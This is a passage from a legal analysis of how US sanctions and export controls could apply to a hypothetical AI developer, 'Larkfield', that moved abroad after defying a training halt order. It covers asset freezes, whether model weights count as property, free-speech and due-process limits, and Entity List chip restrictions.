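American shareholders would not be blocked themselves, because the 50 percent rule extends a block from an owner to the companies it owns, not from a company to its shareholders. They could not buy new shares from Larkfield or collect dividends, and they would probably need a licence to sell the shares they had. Selling can be hard even with permission. When the United States banned new investment in Russia in 2022, OFAC allowed investors to sell their existing holdings, but Davis Polk found its guidance unclear on whether American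 brokers could handle the sales. Losing new American capital would probably do Larkfield more harm, since it spends $500 million a month.

Weitz's *Trump Administration ICC Sanctions Face Setbacks* explains that the ICC order forbids Americans to provide services to blocked persons or receive funds from them. Under an order with the same wording, Larkfield's 900 US-person employees could no longer lawfully work for it anywhere in the world. Working without pay would also be unlawful, because the labour itself is a service. An American engineer in the host state would have to resign, obtain a licence or give up US citizenship, and one who wilfully carried on could face arrest on returning to the United States.

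For now, a general licence allows ICC employees to draw their salaries. Weitz cites the American Civil Liberties Union's account that the sanctions forced American advocates to stop giving the court legal analysis and evidence, though judges have since protected some of that work as free speech.

A freeze would be more likely to shrink Larkfield than to bankrupt it. The company would have $3 billion left and would no longer be paying for 70,000 chips or 900 salaries. If its spending fell in proportion to its chips, to $150 million a month, the money would last 20 months, up from the 16 months it had before the freeze. But it would probably fall behind its competitors, because it would have only 40 percent of its staff and less than a third of its computing power.

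### Can the government freeze model weights?

No court has decided whether model weights are property under IEEPA. The closest guide is a case about Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency. Users pay into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, so outsiders cannot easily connect the deposit to the withdrawal. It consists of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger that a network of independent computers maintains. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen funds. OFAC listed it in August 2022 and replaced the listing with a revised one that November.

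Six users sued over the listing. In 2020 the developers had held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete at least twenty of the programs that ran the pools, so nobody controlled those programs by the time of the listing. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that OFAC had no power to block them.

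The argument depended on whether the programs were "property", a term IEEPA does not define. Willett gave the word its ordinary meaning, something that can be owned. An owner can normally exclude other people, but nobody could stop anyone from using these programs. The government cited OFAC's broader definition, but the court found that everything on OFAC's list could also be owned. The court also found that the programs were not contracts, because there was no other party to make an agreement, and not services, because it saw them as tools people use to provide a service. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, but Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

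The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List on 21 March 2025, according to its notice to the trial court, *Joseph Van Loon et al. v. Department of the Treasury et al* (2025). The users still wanted a judgment, and in April a Texas federal judge permanently barred Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* (2025). The Fifth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a judge in Washington or New York could rule differently.

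Weights that Larkfield keeps to itself look like property under the Fifth Circuit's test. Larkfield decides who may use them, and it can change them, delete its copies or charge for access. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, but Larkfield can exclude others by keeping the files secret. A model that customers reach over the internet is also much like the vending machine, because Larkfield can turn it off. The company's lawyers could argue that a model's automatic answers are not a service, because the opinion describes a service as a form of human effort. That argument probably would not help much, since the contracts with customers are property in any case.

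Even if the government has the power to freeze the weights, using it may achieve little, because weights can be copied. Freezing $5 billion in a bank leaves Larkfield with $5 billion less to spend, but if an American cloud company freezes a copy of the weights in Virginia, Larkfield can keep running another copy on the 30,000 chips in the host state. A US designation does not oblige a foreign data centre to delete that copy.

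The freeze would still bar US persons from buying, hosting or improving the model. If every copy of the weights was in the United States, the freeze could also keep them there, because a typical order prohibits exporting or withdrawing blocked property. A developer that expected a freeze would keep a copy abroad.

Publishing the weights would change the legal position, because Larkfield could not recall the copies or stop strangers from using them. The weights would then be more like the Tornado Cash programs. But Larkfield might keep some rights through the release's licence terms, as an author keeps the copyright in a published book, and it would still control its official download site and any unpublished later version. A court could therefore hold that OFAC may block Larkfield's remaining rights but not the copies on other people's computers.

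Blocking the published files would do little in practice. The Tornado Cash programs kept running throughout the sanctions, and Willett noted that the North Korean hackers could still retrieve their money. OFAC had said that Americans could interact with the open-source code as long as they did not use it to pool or transfer funds. It might similarly let Americans study copies of published weights they already had, but forbid them to pay Larkfield for support or do development work for it.

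The ruling therefore gives a developer an incentive to publish the weights, which is probably the surest way to put them beyond a freeze. But if the government issued the halt order because the model was dangerous, publication might be the outcome it most wanted to avoid. A commercial developer would hesitate to give away its main product, though less so once sanctions had cut off most of its customers.

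### When companies cut off more than they must

Larkfield could spend its $3 billion abroad only if foreign banks kept serving it. The experience of ICC officials suggests many would not. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges and several of its current and former prosecutors, according to the Associated Press's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026).

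Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was added to the list in August 2025 because of a 2020 ruling that authorised an investigation in Afghanistan. In The Irish Times' *‘It's surreal’* (2025), Prost described losing credit cards regardless of the issuing bank or country. A wedding gift sent by bank transfer had been missing for weeks. Amazon cancelled Prost's account, and its voice assistant stopped responding. An e-book disappeared from Prost's device, according to Associated Press' *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa* (2025).

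Much of this was ordinary compliance, since Amazon is an American company. The same explanation covers most of what happened to another judge, Beti Hohler, and much of the trouble that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, had with payments. Hohler told the European Parliament that Apple, Airbnb and PayPal accounts were among those blocked or cancelled overnight, as JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* reports. Guillou's bank cancelled a Visa card because Visa is an American system, according to JusticeInfo's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. heise's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* adds that online bookings through Expedia are cancelled immediately.

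European banks went further than they had to, since US law does not generally require them to close a customer's euro account. Hohler told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that a European bank had immediately closed an account after decades of business, according to osna.fm's *ICC Judge Calls for European Resistance Against US Sanctions Backlash*. Luz Ibáñez, a Peruvian judge, told Middle East Eye that the sanctions had affected accounts at European banks that should work independently of American policy.

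Prost explains in Export Compliance Daily's *Sanctioned ICC Judge Considering Challenging OFAC Listing* (2025) that such firms "simply don't want to take any risks". Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) says that foreign banks and other companies fear losing access to the US banking system. An earlier Human Rights Watch account found that most major financial institutions regularly refuse people on the SDN List even when a transaction has no American link.

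Technology services are harder to judge. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the ICC email address of the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, but Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) says the company denied cutting off the account. The court moved to openDesk, a German alternative to Microsoft's office software. When OFAC listed the court itself, it issued a separate licence allowing email, web hosting and video calls. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar quoted by Cybernews, reads that licence as an attempt to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American suppliers. Officials might be less generous with an AI developer, because they would want to stop it from using American computing.

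Most of these accounts come from the officials themselves, and a bank loses almost nothing by dropping a customer as small as a judge. Larkfield's $2 billion would be worth more to a bank, but a bank that moved $150 million a month for a sanctioned company could not plausibly claim that it hadn't noticed. Banks that depend on dollar clearing would therefore probably refuse to pay out, leaving Larkfield with the $1 billion in its local bank.

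At the lower rate of spending, that would last less than seven months. Larkfield could petition OFAC to remove it from the list, but Chambers reports that OFAC aims to send only its first questionnaire within 90 days and often asks further questions after that. By the time the first questionnaire arrived, Larkfield might have spent nearly half its remaining money.

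## Limits a court could impose: exempt information, speech and due process

Larkfield could sue as soon as the freeze took effect, without waiting for OFAC's questionnaire, because sanctions rules usually let American lawyers represent a blocked client in US courts. Three sanctioned ICC judges are suing in New York under a licence that allows this, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al*. Larkfield's lawyers would probably rely on IEEPA's exemption for information, on free speech and on the right to a fair procedure. They could also argue that OFAC had no good reason for targeting the company.

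### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the President "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". *Defendants’ Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a government brief in one of the ICC cases, quotes the passage. The exemption covers both commercial and free exchanges, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its list of examples, which is not exhaustive, includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover more media.

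This protection does not cover exports that national security export controls already cover, that officials control to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons, or that the espionage laws forbid. These exceptions do not apply to imports, so they would not affect text that Larkfield's models sent into the United States from abroad.

Courts have already used the exemption to block one attempt to use IEEPA against a technology company. In August 2020 President Trump issued an order against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then told American app stores to stop distributing the app, and planned to bar American companies, starting in November, from hosting its data or carrying its traffic.

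TikTok sued in Washington, and the government argued in *TikTok v. Trump* that it was regulating business services between companies, not banning videos. Judge Carl Nichols answered that the statute also forbids indirect regulation of informational materials, which included the videos and pictures on TikTok. The government also invoked the espionage exception, but Nichols found it implausible that users' films, photographs and art fell under the espionage laws. He blocked the app-store ban on 27 September 2020, hours before it was due to start, and the remaining restrictions on 7 December.

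Three Americans who made a living from TikTok videos brought a separate case in Philadelphia, *Marland v. Trump*. Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for them on 30 October on the same ground. The case is useful to Larkfield because the plaintiffs were users of the service and did not need to rely on any right of its foreign owner.

Both decisions were preliminary rulings by trial judges, so other courts do not have to follow them. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021 before any appeals court had ruled. Congress later passed a separate law to force a sale of the app. The IEEPA exemption did not apply to that law, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. Congress could pass a similar law aimed at a departed developer.

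How much the exemption would help Larkfield depends on what the government tried to stop.

**Research papers** are the easiest case because they are publications. Americans could read Larkfield's papers and probably pay for them, but they might not be allowed to help write them. OFAC's rules generally do not exempt material that was "not fully created and in existence" when the parties made their deal, or the service of improving it. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted that distinction in *United States v. Amirnazmi*, which involved a chemical engineer convicted of violating the Iran sanctions by marketing industrial software to Iranian buyers.

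Whether the exemption covers **model weights** is harder to decide. They are data in a file, and the statute exempts information regardless of its format. But they are also the working part of a product, and someone who opens the file learns almost nothing from reading it. The government could strengthen its case by putting the weights under national security export controls, since the exemption would then probably no longer cover sending them abroad. This would work better for secret weights than for published ones because, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, the EAR generally do not cover software or data that anyone may freely obtain and pass on.

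**Model outputs** look more like ordinary information. If a customer in Ohio asks Larkfield's model for a report, a document arrives from the host state. The government would reply that the report did not exist when the customer paid for it, so OFAC's rule about unfinished work excludes it from the exemption. That reply has a weakness, because a newspaper that subscribes to a news wire also pays for stories nobody has written yet, and Congress put news wire feeds on its list of exempt materials.

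**Paid access** combines the output with a service. Larkfield would argue that a ban on subscriptions indirectly blocks information, as a ban on app stores did. The government would compare the subscription to renting a machine. A court might accept Larkfield's argument for a chatbot that answers questions but reject it for an agent that runs a customer's accounts, because the agent's customer is mostly buying labour.

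Even if Larkfield won on all these points, the $5 billion in New York would stay frozen, because a bank deposit is not information. But winning could help with the 70,000 rented chips. Nichols blocked the ban on hosting TikTok's data because the hosting served to deliver videos, and the chips used to answer customers' questions serve a similar purpose. A training run, however, delivers nothing until it ends. If officials had licensed service to existing customers and cut off only training, as they might under a carefully drafted halt order, Larkfield would have little to argue under the exemption.

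### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment's protection of speech binds Congress as well as the President. A new statute could therefore override the information exemption but not a First Amendment argument.

The best-known case on software began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated the program as a munition and said he would need an export licence to publish it. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence at their discretion, with no firm deadline and no real review by a court. The panel held that this licensing system was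 a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

*Bernstein* has limited value as a precedent. The panel said it was not holding that all software is expressive, and it did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version that only a machine reads. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before that happened. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

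The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government may have a stronger case for restricting weights than for restricting other software. Weights tell a computer what to do, but people cannot read or interpret them, so on this view they are purely functional. If the ruling in *Bernstein* depended on programmers reading each other's code, it does not extend to weights.

Larkfield could answer that the First Amendment protects recorded music, though nobody reads the groove of a vinyl record either. The comparison is imperfect because a record holds a performance that someone chose to give, while a set of weights holds no particular message until a user prompts the model. A better answer may be that researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check and extend their results. That argument would help a laboratory releasing a model to the public more than a company keeping one secret.

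Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could still have grounds to restrict them. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York held, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, that code both expresses ideas and performs functions, and that regulation of its functions faces a more lenient test than regulation of the ideas it expresses. A halt order over a model's ability to design a pathogen would concern what the weights do, so it would be much easier to defend than an order over the political opinions in the model's answers.

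### Foreign speakers

Bernstein was in California when he sued, but a developer that has left the United States may have no First Amendment protection.

Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer by training, reports to the United Nations on the Palestinian territories. The United States sanctioned her in July 2025 for urging the International Criminal Court to prosecute Israelis and Americans. She had lived in Washington from 2012 to 2015 and still owned a condominium there, and her daughter is a US citizen. Her husband and daughter sued because the UN would not let her do so herself.

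On 13 May 2026 Judge Richard Leon found that Albanese had "substantial connections" to the United States, enough to claim First Amendment protection for what she had said abroad. He blocked the sanctions because the government had punished her for giving a non-binding opinion. OFAC took her name off the SDN List on 20 May. JNS's *US appeals court reinstates sanctions against Francesca Albanese* (2026) reports that an appeals court restored the sanctions on 22 May.

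On 15 June, the same court, the D.C. Circuit (2026), let the government enforce most of the sanctions during the appeal and gave its reasons. Judge Katsas, joined by one of the other two judges, wrote that the First Amendment does not extend to what foreigners say abroad. In his view, the condominium did not change this, because a foreigner who owns property in the United States may use the Fifth Amendment to defend that property but does not gain a right to free speech in Tunisia. The government repeated the argument in its main appeal brief in September, according to JNS's *First Amendment doesn’t protect Albanese’s overseas speech, Trump admin says*. The sanctions were still in force in late November.

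Larkfield's foreign parent would be in much the same position as Albanese, though it would have more money and probably get less sympathy. Its best response would be to sue through whatever it still had in the United States. An American subsidiary could object to restrictions on its own speech because it is an American company. If it published research or ran a website, a court would have to consider those activities separately from the parent's.

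Customers and employees could not easily assert the parent's rights in court. Leon let Albanese's family assert hers only because the UN had refused her permission to sue, whereas nothing would stop Larkfield from suing in its own name.

### Americans who deal with the company

Sanctions on a foreigner also restrict Americans, who have First Amendment rights wherever they live. In lawsuits over the International Criminal Court (ICC) sanctions, Americans have had much more success than the people sanctioned.

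On 18 July 2025, a federal judge in Maine ruled for two American human rights advocates in *Smith v. Trump*, finding a likely First Amendment violation. On 30 July, in *Rona v. Trump*, Judge Jesse Furman in New York went further and permanently barred the government from enforcing the ban on services to sanctioned persons against two law professors. The professors had trained International Criminal Court staff, given advice and filed briefs in support of the court, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons*. Furman reasoned that the ban was content-based because it restricted their speech only if it helped a sanctioned official. Such a restriction survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. According to Just Security, the government had offered too little evidence to justify the ban,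 and the injunction covered only the two plaintiffs.

In the Maine case, the government argued in *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that there was no real dispute, because the information exemption and OFAC's guidance already protected the advocates, who could have asked OFAC if they were unsure. The case was still in court the following May. Smith and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Supplemental Authority*, pointed out that Leon had rejected a similar argument about Albanese's daughter. OFAC had licensed ordinary dealings between the girl and her mother, but Leon wrote that she "should not have to retain a lawyer" to find out whether she could buy a gift.

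Furman then granted protection in October 2026 to two advocacy groups that wanted to send evidence to the ICC. Mail & Guardian's *US court blocks sanctions on groups assisting ICC Gaza investigation* (2026) notes that one of them had held back its submissions for fear of prosecution. On 23 November Furman extended the protection to anyone who provides or receives "speech-based services". The government objected that the Supreme Court had told judges in 2025 to protect only the parties before them. According to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*, Furman replied that this instruction did not necessarily overrule older decisions allowing broader relief where a rule restricts too much speech. The parties had until 1 December to propose wording for the final order.

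These rulings could help an American lawyer who advised Larkfield, a scientist who commented on its safety research, or a university that invited Larkfield's researchers to speak. Weitz cites a 2024 letter in which OFAC accepted that merely hosting listed people for political dialogue was not prohibited.

These protections would help most of Larkfield's 900 US-person employees less. An engineer who repairs a cooling system is not speaking, and the government would argue that one who writes training code is mainly building a product. It would also argue that the ban covers all work for Larkfield, whatever the employee says or believes. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court in 2010 upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. A court might be more reluctant to uphold such a ban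 for an AI company that nobody accuses of violence.

American users could rely on an older case, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If Americans have a right to receive foreign pamphlets, they may also have a right to receive a foreign model's answers. That would support letting them read what Larkfield's model writes, but it would not oblige a bank to release Larkfield's money. Officials could respond by licensing access while keeping the payments in a blocked account.

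### Notice, reasons and seizure

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means telling the owner why and listening to a reply. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures and often requires a judge's warrant. OFAC freezes assets without a warrant and before hearing from the owner, and it may keep much of its evidence secret. Two American charities persuaded courts that OFAC had violated these protections.

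OFAC froze the assets of Al Haramain's Oregon branch in February 2004 while it investigated links to terrorism, and designated the charity seven months later. It gave the charity only part of its reasons. The federal appeals court in San Francisco found that this violated due process because the freeze had left the charity unable to spend anything, the risk of a mistake was high, and OFAC had not shown that withholding its reasons helped national security. The court also held that the freeze was a seizure for which OFAC should have obtained a warrant. In a passage quoted by WilmerHale, it said that a blocking order "effectively shuts down the private entity".

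In February 2006, OFAC froze the funds of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while investigating its alleged support for Hamas. It relied on the power Congress added in 2001 to freeze property during an investigation. In 2009 James Carr, a federal judge in Ohio, ruled that the freeze was a seizure because it interfered with an American corporation's possession of its property. He also found that OFAC had told the charity too little for it to defend itself.

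Neither charity gained much by winning in court. The appeals court decided that the violation of Al Haramain's due process rights was harmless, because the evidence supported the designation and a fairer procedure would not have changed the result. WilmerHale reports that at least one court has also found an unlawful seizure harmless, because IEEPA permitted the freeze itself. Carr gave the government a chance to show afterwards that it had had probable cause, rather than ordering OFAC to release KindHearts' money at once. That case ended in a settlement under which the charity closed.

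Other judges have been less receptive to constitutional challenges. A court dismissed the due process claim of the Islamic American Relief Agency, a Missouri charity, partly because OFAC had to act before the assets could be moved. Some courts also hold that an IEEPA freeze is not a seizure under the Fourth Amendment.

A court might decide the question of harmless error differently for an AI developer. Whether a charity sent money to a terrorist group is largely a matter of record, but whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a freeze may depend on technical tests, and the developer knows its model better than OFAC does. If Larkfield could show that officials had misread an evaluation and that it would have corrected them, a court would find it harder to say that a hearing would have made no difference. But if the criterion was simply training above a certain size in defiance of a halt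 order, and Larkfield had done so, it would have had little to correct.

### How the protections shrink abroad

Al Haramain and KindHearts were American organisations, but a foreign company's right to due process in the United States depends largely on its presence and property there. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit let the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, claim due process because it had an open presence in a Washington office building and a small bank account. A year later the same court rejected a claim by two foreign organisations that controlled no property in the country.

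Larkfield, with $5 billion in New York, could therefore bring a due process claim. If it moved all its money abroad before the freeze, it would probably lose that claim, but it would still be better off because it would lose much less to the freeze. The developers with the strongest claims are likely to be those that still have money in the United States because they left in a hurry or trusted the U.S. government.

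The warrant requirement is even less certain to apply once the developer has moved abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches of a non-resident foreigner's property abroad. That ruling does not settle the question for a New York bank account, which is in the United States, but Carr's reasoning in *KindHearts* rested on the rights of an American corporation.

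Plaintiffs who have a right to sue may also still lose. Two of the ICC judges who are suing, Kimberly Prost and Solomy Balungi Bossa, had bank accounts in New York. They argued that OFAC had frozen their money without notice or a hearing, and had in effect taken it without compensation. On 23 November 2026 Furman, who had ruled for the Americans, dismissed all but one of these judges' claims (Fredly 2026, *Judge Refuses To Block Trump's Sanctions On ICC Judges Who Targeted US*). The Supreme Court's tariff decision did not help them. Furman held that IEEPA gave the President authority for the sanctions, which he called sharp departures from American tradition that he was "not free to second-guess" (JNS, *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*).

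The judges filed their suit on 24 June, and the court refused them temporary relief five months later. Larkfield would use up three-quarters of its last $1 billion in that time.

### Challenging the choice of target

The claim Furman allowed to proceed is that the Secretary of State acted arbitrarily when he designated the three judges. It rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A foreign company can bring a claim under that act without proving that it has constitutional rights.

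The court looks at the administrative record, the file of evidence that officials relied on. According to WilmerHale, a judge may fault officials mainly for considering something Congress did not intend them to, ignoring an important part of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts their own evidence. A court may also invalidate a decision if officials did not state their real reasons and there is strong evidence of bad faith, but political influence alone is not enough. If a President publicly called Larkfield's founders traitors, the company's lawyers could cite that as evidence of bad faith.

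Foreign technology companies have occasionally won court challenges to blacklisting. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies it linked to China's military, which barred Americans from investing in it. Two months later a judge in Washington suspended the restriction because the Pentagon's evidence was thin. It included an award the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder, and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. The government dropped the listing that May.

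Larkfield could not count on the government to be so careless. Officials who had already issued a halt order would have a file on the company, with test results and its history of refusal. Furman declined to suspend the ICC sanctions partly because he had not yet seen the administrative record, and said that without it he could not conclude that the judges were likely to win. Even if Larkfield won a final judgment, OFAC might designate it again with a better explanation.

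An Entity List designation is harder to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a company cannot sue on the ground that BIS acted arbitrarily. It can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. The court required an obvious violation of the statute, and the statute gives officials broad discretion by allowing listings for foreign policy reasons.

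The due process argument is weaker too, because the listing freezes no assets and a foreign company has no obvious constitutional right to buy controlled American goods in future. Larkfield could ask the officials who listed it to remove it from the list.

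## The Entity List and other export controls on the developer

Export controls continue to apply to goods after they leave the US, so they can restrict foreign sellers that an asset freeze might not. Suppose a dealer in Dubai has a stock of American-designed AI chips. If OFAC had only blocked Larkfield, the dealer might be able to sell to it for euros without breaking US law. If BIS had put Larkfield on the Entity List, the dealer would need a US licence, because the EAR still apply to the chips.

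### Whom officials can list, and on what grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of "foreign persons" who threaten US national security and foreign policy. The term excludes US persons, so BIS could not have listed Larkfield before it moved abroad. BIS can list the new parent company in the host state and any laboratory the group has incorporated abroad, but not the American founders, wherever they live.

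A developer might move its computers and staff abroad but keep its parent company in Delaware. BIS could not add the parent to the Entity List, but it could add the foreign subsidiary that runs the data centre. This would have nearly the same effect if the chips go to that subsidiary.

The regulations set a fairly low standard. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Examples in the regulations include helping terrorists, obstructing a check on how a buyer uses American goods, and behaving in a way that risks breaking the export rules. Training an AI model in defiance of a halt order is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. The test results behind the halt order could supply the specific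 facts.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides which companies are on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so even if Larkfield later agreed to obey the halt order, a single department could keep it on the list.

BIS has already listed AI developers, though for different reasons. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, along with about 80 other organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, the Commerce Department said it listed the academy for developing AI models and advanced chips for Chinese military use, and for trying to acquire American technology for that purpose. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials gave similar grounds in December 2022 for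 listing a group of Chinese AI chip companies, citing their close ties to organisations that support China's military.

Those grounds involve a rival's armed forces, and Larkfield may have no connection to any. A policy statement that BIS issued in May 2025 is a little more relevant to Larkfield, because it treats training itself as a possible reason for listing. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS may list a foreign company for training a model on behalf of a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Larkfield could fall under that policy if it took on such a customer to replace lost American revenue. Otherwise, officials would have to argue that the model is dangerous whoever owns it. The standard seems broad enough for that argument,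 which would be hard to defeat in court because judges have limited power to review listings, but BIS would be using the list in a new way.

### How the rules apply to chips made abroad

A listing usually requires a licence for everything "subject to the EAR". The term covers goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, normally 25 percent. An American-designed chip made in Taiwan does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

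The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant that relies on equipment made with that technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools and design software, so the rule can apply to almost every advanced chip.

One version of the rule covers advanced AI chips worldwide, and BIS kept it when it revised its AI rules in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip also stays under the EAR after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. Listing Larkfield would therefore normally restrict its supply of AI chips, even if no American company took part in the sale.

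Other versions apply only to companies whose entries on the Entity List carry a numbered footnote. BIS wrote the first for Huawei in 2020 and another for Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2022. It added footnote 5 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which was mainly about chip manufacturing. A footnote could matter to Larkfield because a data centre needs much more than AI chips. A Korean company might be free to sell Larkfield memory made in Korea if Larkfield's entry had no footnote, but would probably need a licence if the entry had the supercomputing footnote.

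Larkfield could look for chips from a country that does not cooperate with Washington, but this would also carry legal risks. In May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, "risks violating" the EAR. According to Mondaq, BIS told buyers to check first that the supplier had every authorisation it needed. Larkfield's foreign managers might ignore the warning, but its American engineers would risk more by doing so.

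### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

The Entity List has traditionally had no equivalent of OFAC's 50 percent rule, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying until BIS listed it by name. For example, BIS listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023, but had to add six of its subsidiaries two years later, including some that the group had used to get around the first listing, according to Tom's Hardware.

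BIS tried to solve the problem with its affiliates rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2025. The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own, using the same 50 percent test as OFAC. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains that if an owner's listing carries a footnote that triggers a foreign direct product rule, that rule also applies to the subsidiary.

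The rule is not in force. It took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, after the two governments had extended the truce to the same date. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* says the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the rule has not been repealed and that BIS can bring it back without further notice.

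In early December 2026, listing Larkfield's parent company would not by itself cover a laboratory that the parent wholly owned. BIS could name both, since it would know the group's structure. Companies that Larkfield set up afterwards would be harder to cover, because each would be free to buy chips until officials found it. A dealer that knew the chips were really for the listed parent would still break the rules by selling them to a new subsidiary.

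Two gaps would remain even if the rule came back. It considers only ownership, so a venture in which Larkfield held 49 percent and appointed every manager would not be covered automatically. It also leaves out companies organised in the United States. An American subsidiary of Larkfield could buy chips for use in the United States, but would need a licence to ship them to its listed parent. Two senators introduced a bill in August 2026 that would require BIS to review whether American affiliates of listed companies can get goods that their foreign parents cannot, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

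Officials also could not rely on an OFAC designation to trigger the export rules. The affiliates rule covers people on the SDN List only if they were listed under certain sanctions programmes, including those on Russia, terrorism, narcotics and weapons of mass destruction. A new AI programme would not count unless BIS added it. If the government wanted both an asset freeze and a worldwide ban on chip sales to Larkfield, it would probably have to designate the company separately under sanctions and export controls.

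### What Larkfield could no longer buy

**New chips** are the main target, and the effect of a listing would depend on the host state. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), advanced AI chips already needed a licence for about 40 countries, including most of the Middle East. If Larkfield had moved to one of these countries, officials could refuse its licences without listing it. In most of Western Europe, it could buy chips freely until BIS listed it.

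In November 2026, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil joined the countries subject to the licence requirement. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports each sale. A developer that moved its legal seat and headquarters to Singapore would presumably lose the exemption and need licences that it had not needed as an American company.

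Larkfield might avoid buying chips by asking its host to buy them and rent them to it. The licence requirement applies when a listed company is the buyer, the recipient or the end user of the goods. A host with hundreds of customers could plausibly describe itself as the end user. A host that bought 30,000 chips for Larkfield alone would have a much weaker case. BIS already takes this view of Chinese companies under a separate rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS can treat an export to a data centre as an export on behalf of a remote customer that uses more than half of the centre's computing power. Officials could apply the same reasoning to a listed developer, though no rule yet obliges them to.

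Losing access to **spare parts** would hurt Larkfield more slowly. If 5 percent of the 30,000 chips in the host state failed each year and Larkfield could not replace them, it would have about 23,000 left after five years. By then the remaining chips would be several generations old, and their age would probably hurt Larkfield more than the failures.

**Software** is also subject to the EAR, but freely available material is excluded, so Larkfield could keep downloading open-source tools for training models. It would probably need a licence for updates to a chip maker's private software, or to a driver that anyone may download but nobody may redistribute. Without those updates, its machines would still run on the old versions, with whatever faults and security holes those contained.

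**American technical help** is the hardest part to predict. A listing restricts the transfer of technology, not work as such. An engineer from an American supplier would need a licence to send Larkfield an unpublished repair manual, but might be allowed to replace a cable without one.

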